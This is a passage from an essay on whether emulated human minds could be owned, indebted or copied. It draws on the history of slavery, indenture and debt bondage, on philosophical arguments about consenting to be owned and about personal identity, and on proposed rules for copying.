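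Shares are harder to pass on to a copy. Suppose an emulation earns $14, of which $4 is surplus, and investors own half of that surplus. She then borrows $40 to create a copy who earns the same. If the investors' share extends to the copy, they take $2 of the copy's surplus and interest takes the other $2, so the copy keeps nothing and can never repay the loan. If their share doesn't extend to the copy, the original can pass her best work to the copy and leave the investors with almost nothing. The founding contract could give existing investors the first chance to finance any copy, so that they would have to pay for a share in her.

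Punishment raises a similar problem. A copy made the day after a fraud remembers committing it, but a copy made the day before took no part in it. Hanson suggests holding every copy responsible for what any of them does, punishing with fines where possible, and letting families buy insurance. This would avoid having to tell the copies apart, though he says it may not be the best rule. A $500 fine on a family of a thousand costs each member 50 cents, which is an eighth of the surplus of a debt-free copy at a wage of $14. An insurer would probably want to monitor its customers before covering them, which would reduce the privacy that Sandberg and Dvorsky want emulations to have. Members who earn $12 and owe $40 each could not pay the fine or the premium, so a court would have to punish them in some way that insurance can't spread, such as pausing them.

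## What the history of bondage shows about statuses between slavery and freedom

Legislators have dealt before with people who owed money for their passage or their freedom, and with owners whose powers the law had limited. The historical record shows what happened once owners, creditors and officials had time to find loopholes in these arrangements, which a model or an opinion survey can't show. But it covers only people who each had one body and could run away, fall ill and testify.

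### The Roman peculium

A Roman slave could own nothing, but many slaves ran shops and farms using a peculium, property that a master let a slave manage as if it were the slave's own. It might include cash, tools, livestock or other slaves. The master still legally owned all of it and could take it back.

The fund let a master back a slave's business while risking little more than he had put in, much as a shareholder can today. If a slave who ran a bakery failed to pay for flour, the supplier could sue the master, but usually only for the value of the fund plus anything the master had gained from the deal.

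Many slaves used the fund to buy their freedom. The master was in effect accepting his own money, but the prospect of freedom gave the slave a reason to make the fund grow. The master could still take the payment and keep the slave, since a promise to a slave did not legally bind him. In the second century AD, the emperors Marcus Aurelius and Lucius Verus introduced a partial remedy. If a third party bought a slave with the slave's own savings, having agreed to free the slave, and then refused, the slave could ask a magistrate to order the buyer to do so.

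The peculium lasted for centuries, perhaps because it took so little from owners. An emulation whose owner can empty her account is still fully owned. She gains some security only if, like the slaves covered by the emperors' ruling, she can appeal to someone other than her owner when a promise is broken.

### Buying oneself by instalments

Slaves in Spanish America could get a stronger claim through *coartación*, from a Spanish verb meaning to limit. A slave and an owner agreed on a price for freedom, and the slave paid it in instalments. Cuban slaves were doing this by the 1590s. The owner could still sell the slave, but not for more than the agreed price, and this limit also bound every later buyer.

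*El canal administrativo de los conflictos entre esclavos y amos* (Varella 2011) prints a Cuban deed of 1789 that shows how this worked. Joaquín, aged about 19, was worth 400 pesos, but his owner's aunt had left instructions that he could be freed or sold to another owner for half his value. The owner, a priest, sold him to a friar for 200 pesos. The deed barred the friar from raising the price. It also let Joaquín keep half his working time for himself, to match the half of his price that the aunt had waived.

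Owners disputed whether slaves who paid half their price were always entitled to half their working time. In 1833 the lawyer José Serapio Mojarrieta complained that *síndicos*, the town officials who represented slaves against their owners, were claiming this entitlement. Regulations of 1842 did not settle the question, but they barred owners from refusing a first payment of 50 pesos or more. If the two sides could not agree on a price, each had an appraiser, and a third decided if those two disagreed. The regulations also provided that a mother's partial payments did not benefit her children, whom her owner could sell like any other slaves.

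Varella follows the case of Valentina Travieso, who had cost 600 pesos in 1863. Her owner, a Havana dentist named Miguel Vieta, hired her out for 17 pesos a month and spent nothing on her, "not even a pair of shoes". In 1864, aged 24, she took 50 pesos to the síndico and asked for her price to be set. Vieta wanted 1,300 pesos. The appraisers settled on 950, which left her owing 900.

An owner could also keep collecting part of a slave's earnings while she saved. If 900 pesos of her price remained unpaid, he could fairly take at most nine reales a day, or 27 pesos for a month of 24 working days. These payments came to 36% of the unpaid price each year and did not count toward it. The best-paid women in such work earned six reales a day, or 18 pesos a month. The table applies the same scale to each price in the dispute.

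| Price of freedom | Still owed after her 50 pesos | Monthly payment to the owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,300 pesos (Vieta's demand) | 1,250 pesos | 37.5 pesos |
| 950 pesos (first appraisal) | 900 pesos | 27 pesos |
| 650 pesos (second appraisal) | 600 pesos | 18 pesos |
| 50 pesos (the judge's figure) | Nothing | Nothing |

Even at 650 pesos, the monthly payment would have taken everything the best worker could earn. Valentina gave up her claim at first. Then a second síndico found that Vieta had bribed both appraisers, including the one who was supposed to act for her, a clerk in the first síndico's office. Officials annulled the agreement and ordered the second appraisal. She rejected that too and sued, and a judge ordered her freedom for the 50 pesos she had already paid. Vieta appealed. During the two-year dispute, another doctor certified that she had tuberculosis, so the low final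 price may partly reflect her illness.

Her case was probably better than most. *Wage-Earning Slaves*, Veeser's (2025) review of a book by Varella and Manuel Barcia, reports their conclusion that coartación in nineteenth-century Cuba almost never freed anyone. Owners avoided registering agreements, so slaves could not prove them. A slave who complained often had to wait in a public depot, which hired her out and kept the wages she needed for her next instalment.

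This is a strong conclusion, given that the same book says the sources are too poor for a count. Complaints to officials also over-represent purchases that went wrong, because a slave who paid and left quietly had no reason to file one. The practice seems to have worked better in Spanish Louisiana. 64 Parishes' *Coartación* says that judges there made owners honour the contracts, and that scholars link the right to a marked growth in the number of free people of colour. The free share of Louisiana's black population rose from about 3.5% to 12% in about four decades of Spanish rule.

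Much the same right therefore produced different results. Cuba's sugar boom made slaves more valuable, which gave owners more reason to bribe an appraiser or deliberately lose a document. An emulation's owner would have similar reason to obstruct her self-purchase whenever her labour became scarce, which is also when she could best afford to pay.

### Labour for a passage

In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, many Europeans who could not afford to sail to British America became indentured servants, signing contracts to work there in exchange for their passage, typically for four to seven years. A merchant or ship's captain sold the contract to a colonist on arrival. The servant could take a cruel master to court and usually received clothing, corn or some other payment at the end of the term. But the master could sell the remaining years without the servant's consent, and courts could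 extend the term. Under a Virginia law of 1643, a runaway had to serve twice the time missed.

Indenture generally ended on schedule for those who survived it. But a master had no financial interest in the servant's health after the term ended, so he had good reason to work the servant hard until then.

The Early Americas Digital Archive describes the contract of a Chinese labourer named Chantau, which bound him to ten years in Cuba at four pesos a month plus food and clothing. His employer paid eight pesos for passage and provisions and six for clothes. Together these came to three and a half months of his wages, so repaying them cannot explain a ten-year term. The contract also promised medical care, but time off sick did not count towards the ten years.

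A clause like this would be dangerous for an emulation. If time when she isn't working doesn't count, the holder of her contract could pause her for a decade and still be owed every year. If only calendar time counts, the holder could run her faster and get more work from the same contract. A safer rule for an eight-year contract would end it after eight calendar years or eight subjective years, whichever came first, and would count pauses she did not request toward the calendar years.

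Fixed terms gave some Chinese workers in Cuba a way out of bondage. *Gradual Abolition and the Dynamics of Slave* describes how some of them joined gangs under Chinese contractors when their eight-year contracts ran out. The gangs worked for a set period, collected their pay and left. The workers had previously worked beside slaves on the plantations and received much the same treatment, but their bondage had an end date that did not depend on anyone's appraisal.

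### Debts that did not end

In peonage, a worker may not leave until he has paid off a debt. In 1910 an Alabama court fined Ed Rivers $15 for petty theft and charged him $43.75 in costs. A farmer paid the $58.75, and Rivers agreed to work it off at $6 a month, which would have taken nearly ten months. He quit after about a month. State law made this a crime, so a court convicted him again, fined him one cent and added $87.05 in costs. A second employer paid, and Rivers now owed fourteen and a half months of work. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1914 that the arrangement was peonage, which Congress had banned in 1867.

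Rivers's debt grew without interest, because leaving was a crime and the court billed him for the trial. A founding debt could grow the same way, despite a cap on interest, if an emulation had to pay for the search for her after she moved to another host, or for storage while a court considered her complaint.

Creditors could also prolong a debt through the way they kept accounts. In 1881, 29 workers on a Cuban plantation told officials that they had received no pay for two months. The employer answered that he had paid them in credit at the plantation store. The workers won because the law then required cash, but *Gradual Abolition and the Dynamics of Slave* notes that employers could make workers take credit instead of wages both before and after that brief period. An emulation would be even more vulnerable to this practice if her lender also sold her the electricity and storage she needed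 to run.

Debt bondage is still common. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021, about 0.35% of the world's population. They estimated that in 2016 private employers held 16 million people in forced labour, about half of them in debt bondage. Hanson gave a similar overall share on Overcoming Bias, about 0.3%, and wrote that most of it was debt bondage, but he cited no source. The survey-based estimates could be far off because employers hide forced labour.

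The persistence of debt bondage counts against Hanson's suggestion that debt would be good enough to replace the ownership of emulations. Debt may well satisfy employers, but it is clearly better than slavery for the worker only if she can leave, see the accounts, and eventually finish paying or go bankrupt.

### Laws against cruelty

Many slave societies had laws against the worst treatment, but owners seldom had much reason to fear them. France's Code Noir of 1685 let masters chain and whip slaves but forbade them to torture or mutilate them. In 1788, fourteen slaves in the French colony of Saint-Domingue reported that a planter named Le Jeune had tortured two women. Investigators found the women chained and badly burned, and both died. The judges dismissed the case after other planters came to his defence. In the British Virgin Islands, a planter named Arthur Hodge was hanged in 1811 for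 killing a slave, and historians still cite the case because it was unusual.

A few famous trials aren't enough to calculate a rate of punishment, since nobody counted the offences. Court records also leave out everyone who was too frightened or too far away to complain. Carlo Altieri (2009) finds that slaves in Puerto Rico used the courts fairly often, especially after a new code in 1826, both to seek freedom and to defend themselves against abuse. So slaves in some places could go to court, though a síndico had to speak for them.

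The best evidence that limits on owners can have large effects comes from the last years of slavery in Cuba. In 1880 Spain replaced slavery there with the *patronato*, a sort of apprenticeship. Former owners kept the right to people's labour and could sell that right. They could also use stocks and chains until 1883. In return they had to provide food and clothing and pay a small monthly wage. The government planned to free a quarter of the workers each year from 1885 to 1888.

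The patronato ended two years early. Cuba had about 200,000 slaves in 1877, but only 100,000 people were still under the patronato by 1883 and 25,000 by 1886. *Gradual Abolition and the Dynamics of Slave* attributes part of this speed to an unusual penalty, which freed any worker whose master failed to pay, feed or clothe them. This gave every hungry worker a reason to complain to an official, though the duty had looked harmless because most masters already fed their slaves. On one bankrupt plantation, local authorities ordered the release of 185 people for lack of food and clothing. The master refused, the workers mutinied, and the government sent in the army, but the order stood.

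In the sugar province of Matanzas alone, more than 2,000 people won their freedom by getting a master convicted of a breach. Most members of the boards that heard these cases had closer ties to masters than to workers. Those freed first helped relatives file claims, and abolitionists in Havana gave legal advice.

The penalty alone might have achieved far less in 1820. By the time it was in force, a rebellion begun in 1868 had ended in a treaty that freed the slaves who fought in it, and everyone could see that slavery was ending. Some masters also released workers by agreement because they could hire others. Still, the penalty solved a problem that fines do not, because a slave who reports a master and gets him fined still has to go home with him.

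A legislature that chose limited ownership for emulations could copy this penalty. An owner who broke the limits would have to free the emulation and give her enough computing time to find work. The rule would probably make limited ownership less stable, which might count in the rule's favour for anyone who sees limited ownership as a step towards freedom.

### What American slavery cost

The American South had weak limits on owners, and slavery there was very profitable. In *One Giant Leap*, Hornbeck and Logan (2025) ask whether it was also productive for the country as a whole when the costs to the slaves are counted. They estimate the gain from freeing each person as c − r, where c is the yearly cost of slavery to the enslaved person and r is what the owner pays for the labour, including the price of the slave spread over time. In their model, r also equals the value of what the person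 produces.

One estimate puts the output of a slave in 1860 at $60, averaged over adults and children. About $30 of that went on the slave's keep and $30 to the owner. A free person on a Southern farm produced about $40, because nobody could force free people to work as hard.

The value of c is difficult to estimate. After emancipation, landowners offered about two and a half times normal pay to anyone who would go back to working in gangs, and most people still refused. This suggests a cost of more than $100 a year for the work alone. Adding $80 for control over the rest of a person's time brings c to $180.

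The main estimate uses the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from the extra pay people want for dangerous jobs. A worker who needs 150% more pay to accept an extra 1% risk of dying each year values her life at 150 times her annual income. With an income of $40, that comes to $6,000, or $420 a year at 7% interest.

| What counts as the cost of slavery | Yearly cost per person | Gain from freeing 4 million people | Share of US GDP |
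| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gang labour only | $100 | $0.16 billion | 3.8% |
| Gang labour and control of other hours | $180 | $0.48 billion | 12% |
| Value of a statistical life | $420 | $1.44 billion | 35% |

In this calculation, output falls by $20 per person. On the highest of these estimates, the cost of producing it falls by $380, from $420 to $40, for a net gain of $360. Owners kept only about 7% of what slavery cost the people they owned.

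The 35% figure depends on treating a year in slavery as costing roughly what a year of life is worth. Hornbeck and Logan point to former slaves who said they would rather die than go back, but acknowledge that the true cost could be higher or lower. The $100 figure is better supported because it comes from wages that people actually turned down. Even $100 exceeds the $60 of output, so slavery could enrich owners while destroying more value than it produced.

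Economists disagree about whether output fell after emancipation. *The Economic Geography of American Slavery* (Allen, Chen and Naidu, 2025) estimates that ending slavery raises GDP by 9.1%, because freed people in its model leave farming and move north. Most freed people stayed in the South for another half-century, so the figure is a better estimate of what free movement could have achieved than of what happened just after 1865.

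Hornbeck and Logan argue that legal barriers and the difficulty of borrowing against future wages kept more slaves from buying their freedom, even if it was worth much more to them than to their owners. Judging by the paper's averages, low wages may also have been an obstacle. At 7% interest, the $30 a year that an owner gained from a slave implies a price of about $430. A freed person who earned $40 a year and lived on $30 could pay only $10, about a third of the interest, so better credit would not have helped.

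An emulation would face the same obstacle if she were forced to produce more than she would choose to when free. Her price would reflect the forced output, and she could not repay it from her wage as a free worker. A right to buy herself would therefore need a price based on what free emulations earn, a rule that Valentina's appraisers never had to use.

### Where the comparison with emulations fails

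People take years to raise, which gave some owners a reason to keep slaves alive. Hanson argues that through most of history, high interest rates made raising slave children unprofitable, so owners relied on war for new slaves and often worked the existing ones to death. High slave prices discouraged this in the American South. Hornbeck and Logan quote a slaveholder who wrote in 1849 that slaves had become too expensive to wear out and replace. An emulation's owner can replace her from a saved copy in minutes, and so lacks this reason to keep her alive.

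Copying could also turn the sale of freedom into a fraud. An owner could let an emulation work for years to buy her freedom, release her, then start a copy from an old save and offer the copy the same bargain. In Cuba, a mother's payments toward her own freedom did nothing for her children. The copy's situation would be harsher, because the copy might remember making most of the payments. To prevent this, the terms of sale would have to free every saved state of the emulation, or at least bar the seller from running them.

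Being able to leave helped Cuban slaves win concessions. In 1879, slaves in the east of the island deserted in large numbers or refused to work, and frightened planters promised them immediate wages and freedom in four years. An emulation on a sealed machine could refuse to work but could not run away to join rebels. The owner could also end a strike by restoring the emulations from copies saved the day before it began.

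Restoring an emulation from a backup would also damage the evidence of what she had paid toward her freedom. Cubans who were paying for their freedom often lost their receipts, but they remembered paying. An emulation restored from a January backup would not know that she had made a payment in March. The record of her payments would have to be kept where her owner could not alter it. A free copy of her might be the best person to check it, much as freed Cubans pursued claims for relatives still on the plantations.

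Cuban law treated any slave missing from the official register as free, so an owner who hid someone risked losing the legal right to keep them. This rule would suit emulations better than it suited people. It would make every undeclared copy a free person as soon as anyone found it. Cuban owners weakened the rule by petitioning for years to add names late, and the government did not complete its list of more than 11,000 unregistered slaves until 1883. A register of emulations would need a deadline that officials could not extend, probably the moment a copy first runs.

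## Philosophical arguments about consent to being owned

Hardly anyone enslaved in Cuba or the American South had agreed to it, and many people would say this is the main reason slavery was wrong. Emulations could be different. Hanson expects the first ones to come from volunteers, who can sign contracts. Suppose that before her scan, the contract lawyer signs a deed giving a firm ownership of any emulation made from her brain, with the right to work, copy, punish and erase it. In return, the firm pays her family a million dollars. Nobody has threatened her, and she has read every clause.

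### Contracts to become a slave

The idea that slaves might have consented is very old. Ellerman's *The Historical and Modern Arguments Against Contractual Slavery* begins with Roman law, under which a free person over twenty could let himself be sold and take a share of the price. Later writers also treated enslavement by capture or birth as contractual. Hobbes held that a captive in war agrees to serve in exchange for his life. The German jurist Samuel Pufendorf argued that a slave's child owes the master for everything it ate before it could work, and that a lifetime of service would hardly exceed the debt. A lender could make a similar argument to an emulation who starts life owing for her hardware. In the decade before the Civil War, six American states passed laws that let free Black people become slaves voluntarily, as Ellerman notes in *Inalienable Rights* (2010).

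John Locke argued in 1690 that nobody can sell himself into full slavery, because a man has no right to take his own life and so can't give that right to a master. But Locke accepted what he called "drudgery", in which people sell themselves to a master whose power has limits. The lawyer's deed fails his test because it lets the firm erase her. If the firm gave up its powers to kill and maim her, but kept her checking leases for as long as she ran, Locke would have little to object to. His limit falls roughly between full and limited ownership.

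Locke's argument that people cannot consent to slavery rests on his belief that human lives belong to God. Vallentyne, who defends full self-ownership, would reject it. Locke also wrote that a man enslaved for a capital crime is not wronged, because he can always bring on his own death by resisting his master if he finds life not worth living. An emulation may not have that escape, because if she provokes the firm that owns her into erasing her, it can restart her from a saved copy.

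John Stuart Mill gave a secular argument against letting people sell themselves in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that we leave people's choices alone because we value their freedom. Someone who sells himself uses one choice to give up all the later ones, so valuing his freedom is no longer a reason to allow the sale. Freedom can't require that a person be "free not to be free". Mill would therefore void the lawyer's deed but allow a job she could leave with six months' notice.

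Mill's argument is less helpful between those extremes. A soldier who enlists for six years can't simply resign, yet most people think the commitment binds him. For a fast emulation, those six years could feel like six hundred. A short-lived copy might be owned for only one afternoon, but that would be her whole life. Mill's principle gives a court no way to decide how long a term is too long, or whether to measure it in calendar time or in the time the emulation experiences.

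Robert Nozick wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that he believed a free system would let someone sell himself into slavery. The libertarian Walter Block holds that the only thing wrong with historical slavery was that the slaves had not agreed to it. Some economists have regretted the ban on self-sale for more practical reasons. Frank Knight complained that courts won't enforce contracts for future labour, so a worker can't raise money on what she will earn. If the courts refused to enforce the lawyer's deed, her family might never receive the million dollars, so she might not see the refusal as protecting her.

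Ellerman answers Nozick with a story about a man who envies his rich neighbour's dogs and signs a contract to become one of them, in return for several walks a day and a good piece of meat at dinner. The law can let him sleep in the doghouse. Then the neighbour tires of the arrangement and decides to have the man put down. Almost everybody would call this murder, whatever the contract said, and Nozick reportedly accepted later in life that some rights should be inalienable, meaning that nobody can give them up even by consent. However, the story mainly supports Locke's limit. It shows that a man can't sign away his life years in advance, but someone could accept that and still enforce the rest of the contract.

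### Responsibility cannot change hands

Ellerman argues that a person can promise to become a mere instrument but can't keep the promise, because all they can do is obey, and obeying still involves deciding to act. If I lend you my van and you rob a bank with it, you are the robber. But if I agree to act as your tool and rob the bank on your orders, a court would convict us both, because I still had to decide to do each thing you told me to do.

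Ellerman concludes that a slavery contract is void, however freely a person signed it, because it gives her the legal status of a thing while she remains, in fact, a responsible agent. He traces this argument to the Reformation principle that nobody can believe something on another person's behalf. The contradiction persisted in slave law, where one American judge before the Civil War wrote that slaves were persons when they committed crimes but things in civil acts such as making contracts.

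Suppose the firm orders the owned lawyer to cheat a customer by backdating a lease, and she knows this is fraud. A court that punishes her assumes she could and should have refused, but under the deed her refusals have no legal effect.

This argument rules out limited ownership as well as full ownership. Ellerman says it would also invalidate ordinary employment contracts, which most people accept but he regards as renting people. Anyone who thinks a firm may hire lawyers but not own them has to find a relevant difference between hiring and owning. The obvious one is that an employee can resign. That is a good reason to prefer employment, but Ellerman's argument doesn't depend on it, since a hired criminal is equally responsible for his crimes whether or not he may resign. The argument does allow some divided ownership. Money can be transferred completely, so investors could hold a share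 of an emulation's income, but not votes on what she does.

Emulation could also weaken Ellerman's factual premise. In *Book Review*, a post about *The Age of Em* on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagines bosses who control the reward centres of their workers' brains and give them a simulated stimulant whenever their attention drifts. Such workers would never have, or want, a thought about anything except the task. Courts often excuse people for what they did after being drugged without their knowledge, and might similarly hold the owner responsible for what these workers do. This would come close to a transfer of agency. But Alexander considers this condition worse than slavery, and it would be odd to defend the deed by saying that the firm can fulfil it by destroying most of the person who signed.

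### Whose signature is it?

In the cases so far, the same person signs and serves. Present scanning methods would kill the lawyer, and her emulation would wake up remembering that she signed. Whether the signature is the emulation's own depends on what makes someone the same person over time. The table gives the answers that follow from four views.

| View | One emulation, started after the original's death | Ten copies, started together |
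| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychological continuity, if nobody else has an equal claim | She is the signer | None of them is the signer |
| Branching | She is the signer | All of them signed |
| Bodily continuity | She is a new person | They are ten new people |
| Parfit's view | She is closely connected to the signer, and less so over time | Each is closely connected to the signer, and less so over time |

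Locke also started the modern debate about personal identity. He held that a person extends as far back as her consciousness does. His successors base identity on psychological continuity, an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and traits. On this view a single emulation of the lawyer is the lawyer, so the deed binds the emulation as far as it would have bound the lawyer. But if the firm starts two emulations from the same scan, they can't both be identical to the lawyer without being identical to each other, and they aren't, since one can be asleep while the other works.

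Nozick dealt with this in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) by arguing that a later person is the same as an earlier one only if she continues the earlier person more closely than anyone else does. Two emulations started together would tie, so neither would be the lawyer. A firm could therefore own her if it ran a single emulation, but would own nobody if it started ten together. If one emulation was already running and the firm started others from an old save, the running one would have the best claim to be the lawyer and the rest would be other people. Nozick is the philosopher best known for accepting self-sale, but under his theory of identity the deed would fail for mass copying, the use that would make it most valuable.

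David Lewis proposed in 1976 that when one person divides into two, there were two people all along, who shared a body and history until they separated. If someone signs a deed selling their future copies to a firm for a million dollars, then on this view every copy signed it, and the firm may hold all of them to it. But if the firm later runs ten million copies, the million dollars comes to ten cents each. None of them could have known when signing how many sellers there were, and a contract lawyer would normally object to a deed that did not specify the number.

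On the bodily view, a person is a living human organism, or at least a living brain, so the lawyer is dead. The emulation would then be a new person who seems to remember signing, so the lawyer sold someone else. The nearest comparison is a parent who sells a child before it is born.

The firm could reply that this new person exists only because of the deed. If she would rather live as property than not live at all, it is hard to say whom the deed has harmed, a puzzle philosophers call the non-identity problem. *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) answers with the example of a couple who have a child, planning to give it a happy life and then kill it painlessly at nine so they can spend the money on other things. The parents act wrongly even though the child might well prefer nine years of life to none. At most, the non-identity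 argument excuses the firm for creating the emulation. Once she exists, the firm can free her, so keeping her as property leaves her worse off than she could be.

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), argued that psychological connection matters, not identity. This connection comes in degrees and can hold between one person and several later ones. He applied this idea to promises. In one example, a young Russian nobleman signs away land he expects to inherit and makes his wife promise never to let him revoke the gift, even if he begs her to when he is older. Parfit thought she might reasonably feel that the older man could not release her from her promise to the younger one.

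If a contract's force depends on psychological connections to the person who signed it, the deed would bind the emulation less after twenty years of leases than on her first morning. At a thousand times human speed, those twenty years would pass in about a week. The firm could prevent this weakening by restoring her every evening to her state on the morning after she signed. Parfit's view would then give an owner a reason to erase her memories, though it doesn't follow that the erasures would be acceptable.

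People with different views of personal identity would also demand very different terms before agreeing to be copied. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading-group guide to a chapter of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), one commenter pointed out that egoists who don't identify with their copies would agree to copying with almost no assurances about what happened to the copies. Firms would have to offer these people the least. But if they are right that their copies are other people, they have sold someone else, and if they are wrong, they agreed without understanding that they themselves would be owned.

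### Workers selected or edited to agree

Bostrom doubts that it matters much whether emulated workers are slaves or free, since at a subsistence wage both get only their upkeep. If free workers earned more, investors would profit by copying compliant people, perhaps with some editing, to create "voluntary slaves" who accepted subsistence wages or handed back the surplus.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 18*, apparently Robin Hanson (another reader calls him Robin), replied that workers near subsistence would have little to hand back. He added that most people in history were poor but did not live like slaves. Bostrom is right about the budgets, but a poor free worker can still refuse a beating. Bostrom's point about selection is harder to answer, because a worker chosen for her eagerness may not want to refuse anything.

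Steve Petersen first argued that willing robot servants are permissible in *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007). He defends them again in *Designing People to Serve* (2011), where he imagines a machine called the Person-o-Matic that builds people to order. One button makes an ordinary baby. Others make someone who can resist tobacco, or who loves mathematics, or who likes nothing better than helping others. The last makes someone who takes deep pleasure in clean, folded laundry. Petersen can't find the point in this series where pressing a button becomes wrong. He argues that everyone has desires they didn't choose, and that the launderer is pursuing her own ends even while she serves ours. She also wouldn't have been better off if we had made a sculptor instead, because the sculptor would have been someone else. He admits that he sometimes can't shake the feeling that something is "ethically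 fishy".

In 2020, Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza used a cow from a Douglas Adams novel to try to explain what is wrong with creating a being that willingly sacrifices itself for others. The cow recommends parts of its own body to diners, then cheerfully goes off to shoot itself. It has everything it wants, but it fails to see that its life is worth more than the diners' meal, and Schwitzgebel and Garza blame its makers for this. They conclude that anyone who creates an AI with human moral status should give it a proper appreciation of its own worth.

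Petersen's best reply is that plenty of people are happy in humble jobs. Schwitzgebel accepts this, and describes Cam, a custodian at his university who likes his work and spends his weekends riding a motorcycle through the desert. Schwitzgebel wouldn't object to a robot that chose such a life after a chance to explore its values, provided it would quit if conditions became bad. Classical utilitarians count only pleasure and suffering, so they would probably approve of a world full of delighted slaves, and Schwitzgebel concedes that he has little to offer them.

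An emulated workaholic could easily pass this test, since she may love her work and still know what she is worth. An owner who wanted workers who would put up with anything would have to select for minds more like the cow's.

In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) objects on grounds of autonomy. He argues that a worker who wants only what someone else wants is not governing herself, and that having been made as somebody's tool also impairs her independence. He borrows a story from the philosopher Alfred Mele to show that the history of a desire matters. Ann is an industrious graduate student, and the dean hypnotises Beth, who is more relaxed, into becoming Ann's psychological twin. Only Ann then seems autonomous, even though both women want the same things.

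An emulation selected for her love of work resembles Ann, since she acquired that love in an ordinary human life. An edited emulation looks more like Beth. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes a similar distinction when discussing Emma, an imaginary AI. It argues that even if creating willing servants to order is acceptable, nobody can create Emma from the start to endorse her servitude wholeheartedly. Petersen's defence was about desires that people have from the beginning, which he warns against confusing with brainwashing.

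The firm can't rely on one view of identity to enforce the contract and another to defend the editing. If the copy is a new person, the firm can argue that it never changed anyone's mind, because it edited only a file before she woke up, but then the lawyer's signature doesn't bind her. If the copy is the lawyer, the signature may bind her, but then the firm has rewritten the lawyer's own wishes.

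The firm could avoid the problem by asking the lawyer to approve the edit in advance, much as people choose to take medicine to help them stop smoking. But on the psychological view of personal identity, every change to her character weakens the connection that makes her the same person who signed. The more the firm had to change her to make her enjoy photocopier leases, the less it could rely on her signature.

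### When the willing worker changes her mind

As with Caplan's docile workers, a firm gains little from owning willing workers until one wants to leave. Petersen's defence of creating willing servants does not support keeping unwilling ones. He thinks that a servant might reason herself out of her desire to serve, and that forcing her to continue would then be wrong on almost any ethical view. Bales opposes creating willing servants, but assumes for his argument that they could leave whenever they liked.

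The deed needs its strongest defence when the emulation refuses to honour it. The firm would have to show that people can sell their entire future, which Locke, Mill and Ellerman deny for different reasons. It would also have to show that the emulation is the person who made the sale. The dispute over identity is unresolved, so nobody can prove that she isn't, but a court that enforced the deed would be enslaving someone based on one contested theory. If that theory were wrong, she would never have agreed to the deed.

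*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that governments could consider banning the simulation of living people without their consent. They could also require that sentient digital minds be able to refuse tasks for good reasons and to say that they want to leave. These rules would give the original a say before the scan and the emulation a say afterwards, without requiring a court to decide whether they are the same person.

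Theories of identity matter more for a founding debt, because a loan can be fair even where a sale of the whole person is not. If the emulation is the same person as the lawyer, she borrowed the $40 that paid for her, but if she is a new person, someone else borrowed it in her name. A legislature could let her decide after waking whether to accept the loan, and make the lender bear the loss if she declined. Lenders might do better than they expect, since the first few copies' choices would be a good guide to the next one's.

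## Thought experiments about copying and ending an emulated mind

Letting a new copy decline her loan would not stop the firm from making ten more copies of her, and it would not let her switch herself off. A legislature could give an emulation a veto over being copied, a right to switch herself off, or both, regardless of who owned her or lent her money. There is little historical precedent to draw on, because nobody has ever copied or restarted a person. Most thinking about these powers uses invented cases, some from fiction.

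### Four rules for copying

Suppose a firm wants ten more copies of the contract lawyer. The law could leave the decision to her owner, let her refuse, require her whole copy family to agree, or make the firm apply to the state for a licence. The table takes three practical matters and gives the answers that seem to fit each rule best.

| Who decides | Who pays if a copy is miserable or can't earn her keep | What becomes of an unlawful copy | Selling consent in advance |
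| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The owner | The owner, until he erases her | The owner takes her back or erases her | Possible, since he can sell the whole emulation |
| The emulation, by veto | Whoever ordered the copy | She goes free and can sue whoever made her | Possible for a stated number of copies |
| The copy family | The family | The family takes her in | Possible, so a majority could sell a member's consent |
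| The state, by licence | The applicant, out of a deposit | She goes free at the offender's expense | Impossible |

If the owner decides, he loses little by making a bad copy, because he can erase her and try again. Even a sympathetic owner may behave badly, as Egan imagined in *Permutation City* (1994). Paul Durham has copied himself four times for research, and each copy ended itself within fifteen minutes of waking. He has rerun them hundreds of times with changes to their surroundings, hoping one would stay. When the fifth copy wakes and tries to end itself, it finds that Durham has secretly disabled the exit because he couldn't afford another scan.

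The fifth copy remembers freely agreeing to all this. He realises that he prepared for the scan by thinking about the man who would stay outside, so he never really faced what would happen to the one inside.

This complicates Hanson's forecast that emulations who can veto copies "feel stronger ownership of their existence". The forecast is plausible for a copy who wakes to roughly what she expected. But Durham's copy could also have said no, and remembering this only makes him feel like a fool. A person deciding whether to veto a copy may imagine that her old life will continue and somebody else will get the leases.

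The law could correct for this by assigning the two lives at random. In Hanson's 1994 example, the original lawyer always keeps her spouse and job. If a random draw just after the copying decided which of the two went home, she would have to think much harder about the new life before agreeing to it. The spouse couldn't object to the result, since the two would be identical. Random assignment works only between emulations, because a living human can't swap places with her scan.

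A veto also does nothing about the few people who never use it. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), a list of tentative claims about how humans and digital minds might live together, warns that one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass". Suppose 999 out of 1,000 lawyers refuse a miserable job, but the last one accepts it and agrees to be copied ten thousand times. The firm can then fill every post with a copy who remembers consenting, so the 999 refusals do nothing to improve the job.

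A family of copies that decides together whether to make another has better information, because its older members know what the work is like. But its interests are partly commercial, so it might reject a copy who would have had a good life, on the grounds that she would lower everyone else's wages. Requiring unanimity lets one member in a million block the rest, while under majority rule the branch that copies itself fastest will soon control the vote.

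Bostrom and Shulman want the state to regulate the creation of digital minds. Firms that create minds for profit may lack a parent's concern for them, so they think the law has to prevent the creation of minds whose lives would not be good enough. They add that a universal basic income could not be sustained if minds could be copied without limit.

A licence could require a deposit to cover a copy's running costs. On the made-up figures used for founding debt, a copy costs $40 to create and $10 a year to run. At 5% interest, a deposit of $200 would keep her running indefinitely even if she never earned anything, but it would raise the upfront cost of each copy from $40 to $240. A deposit of $20 would keep her running at a tenth of human speed.

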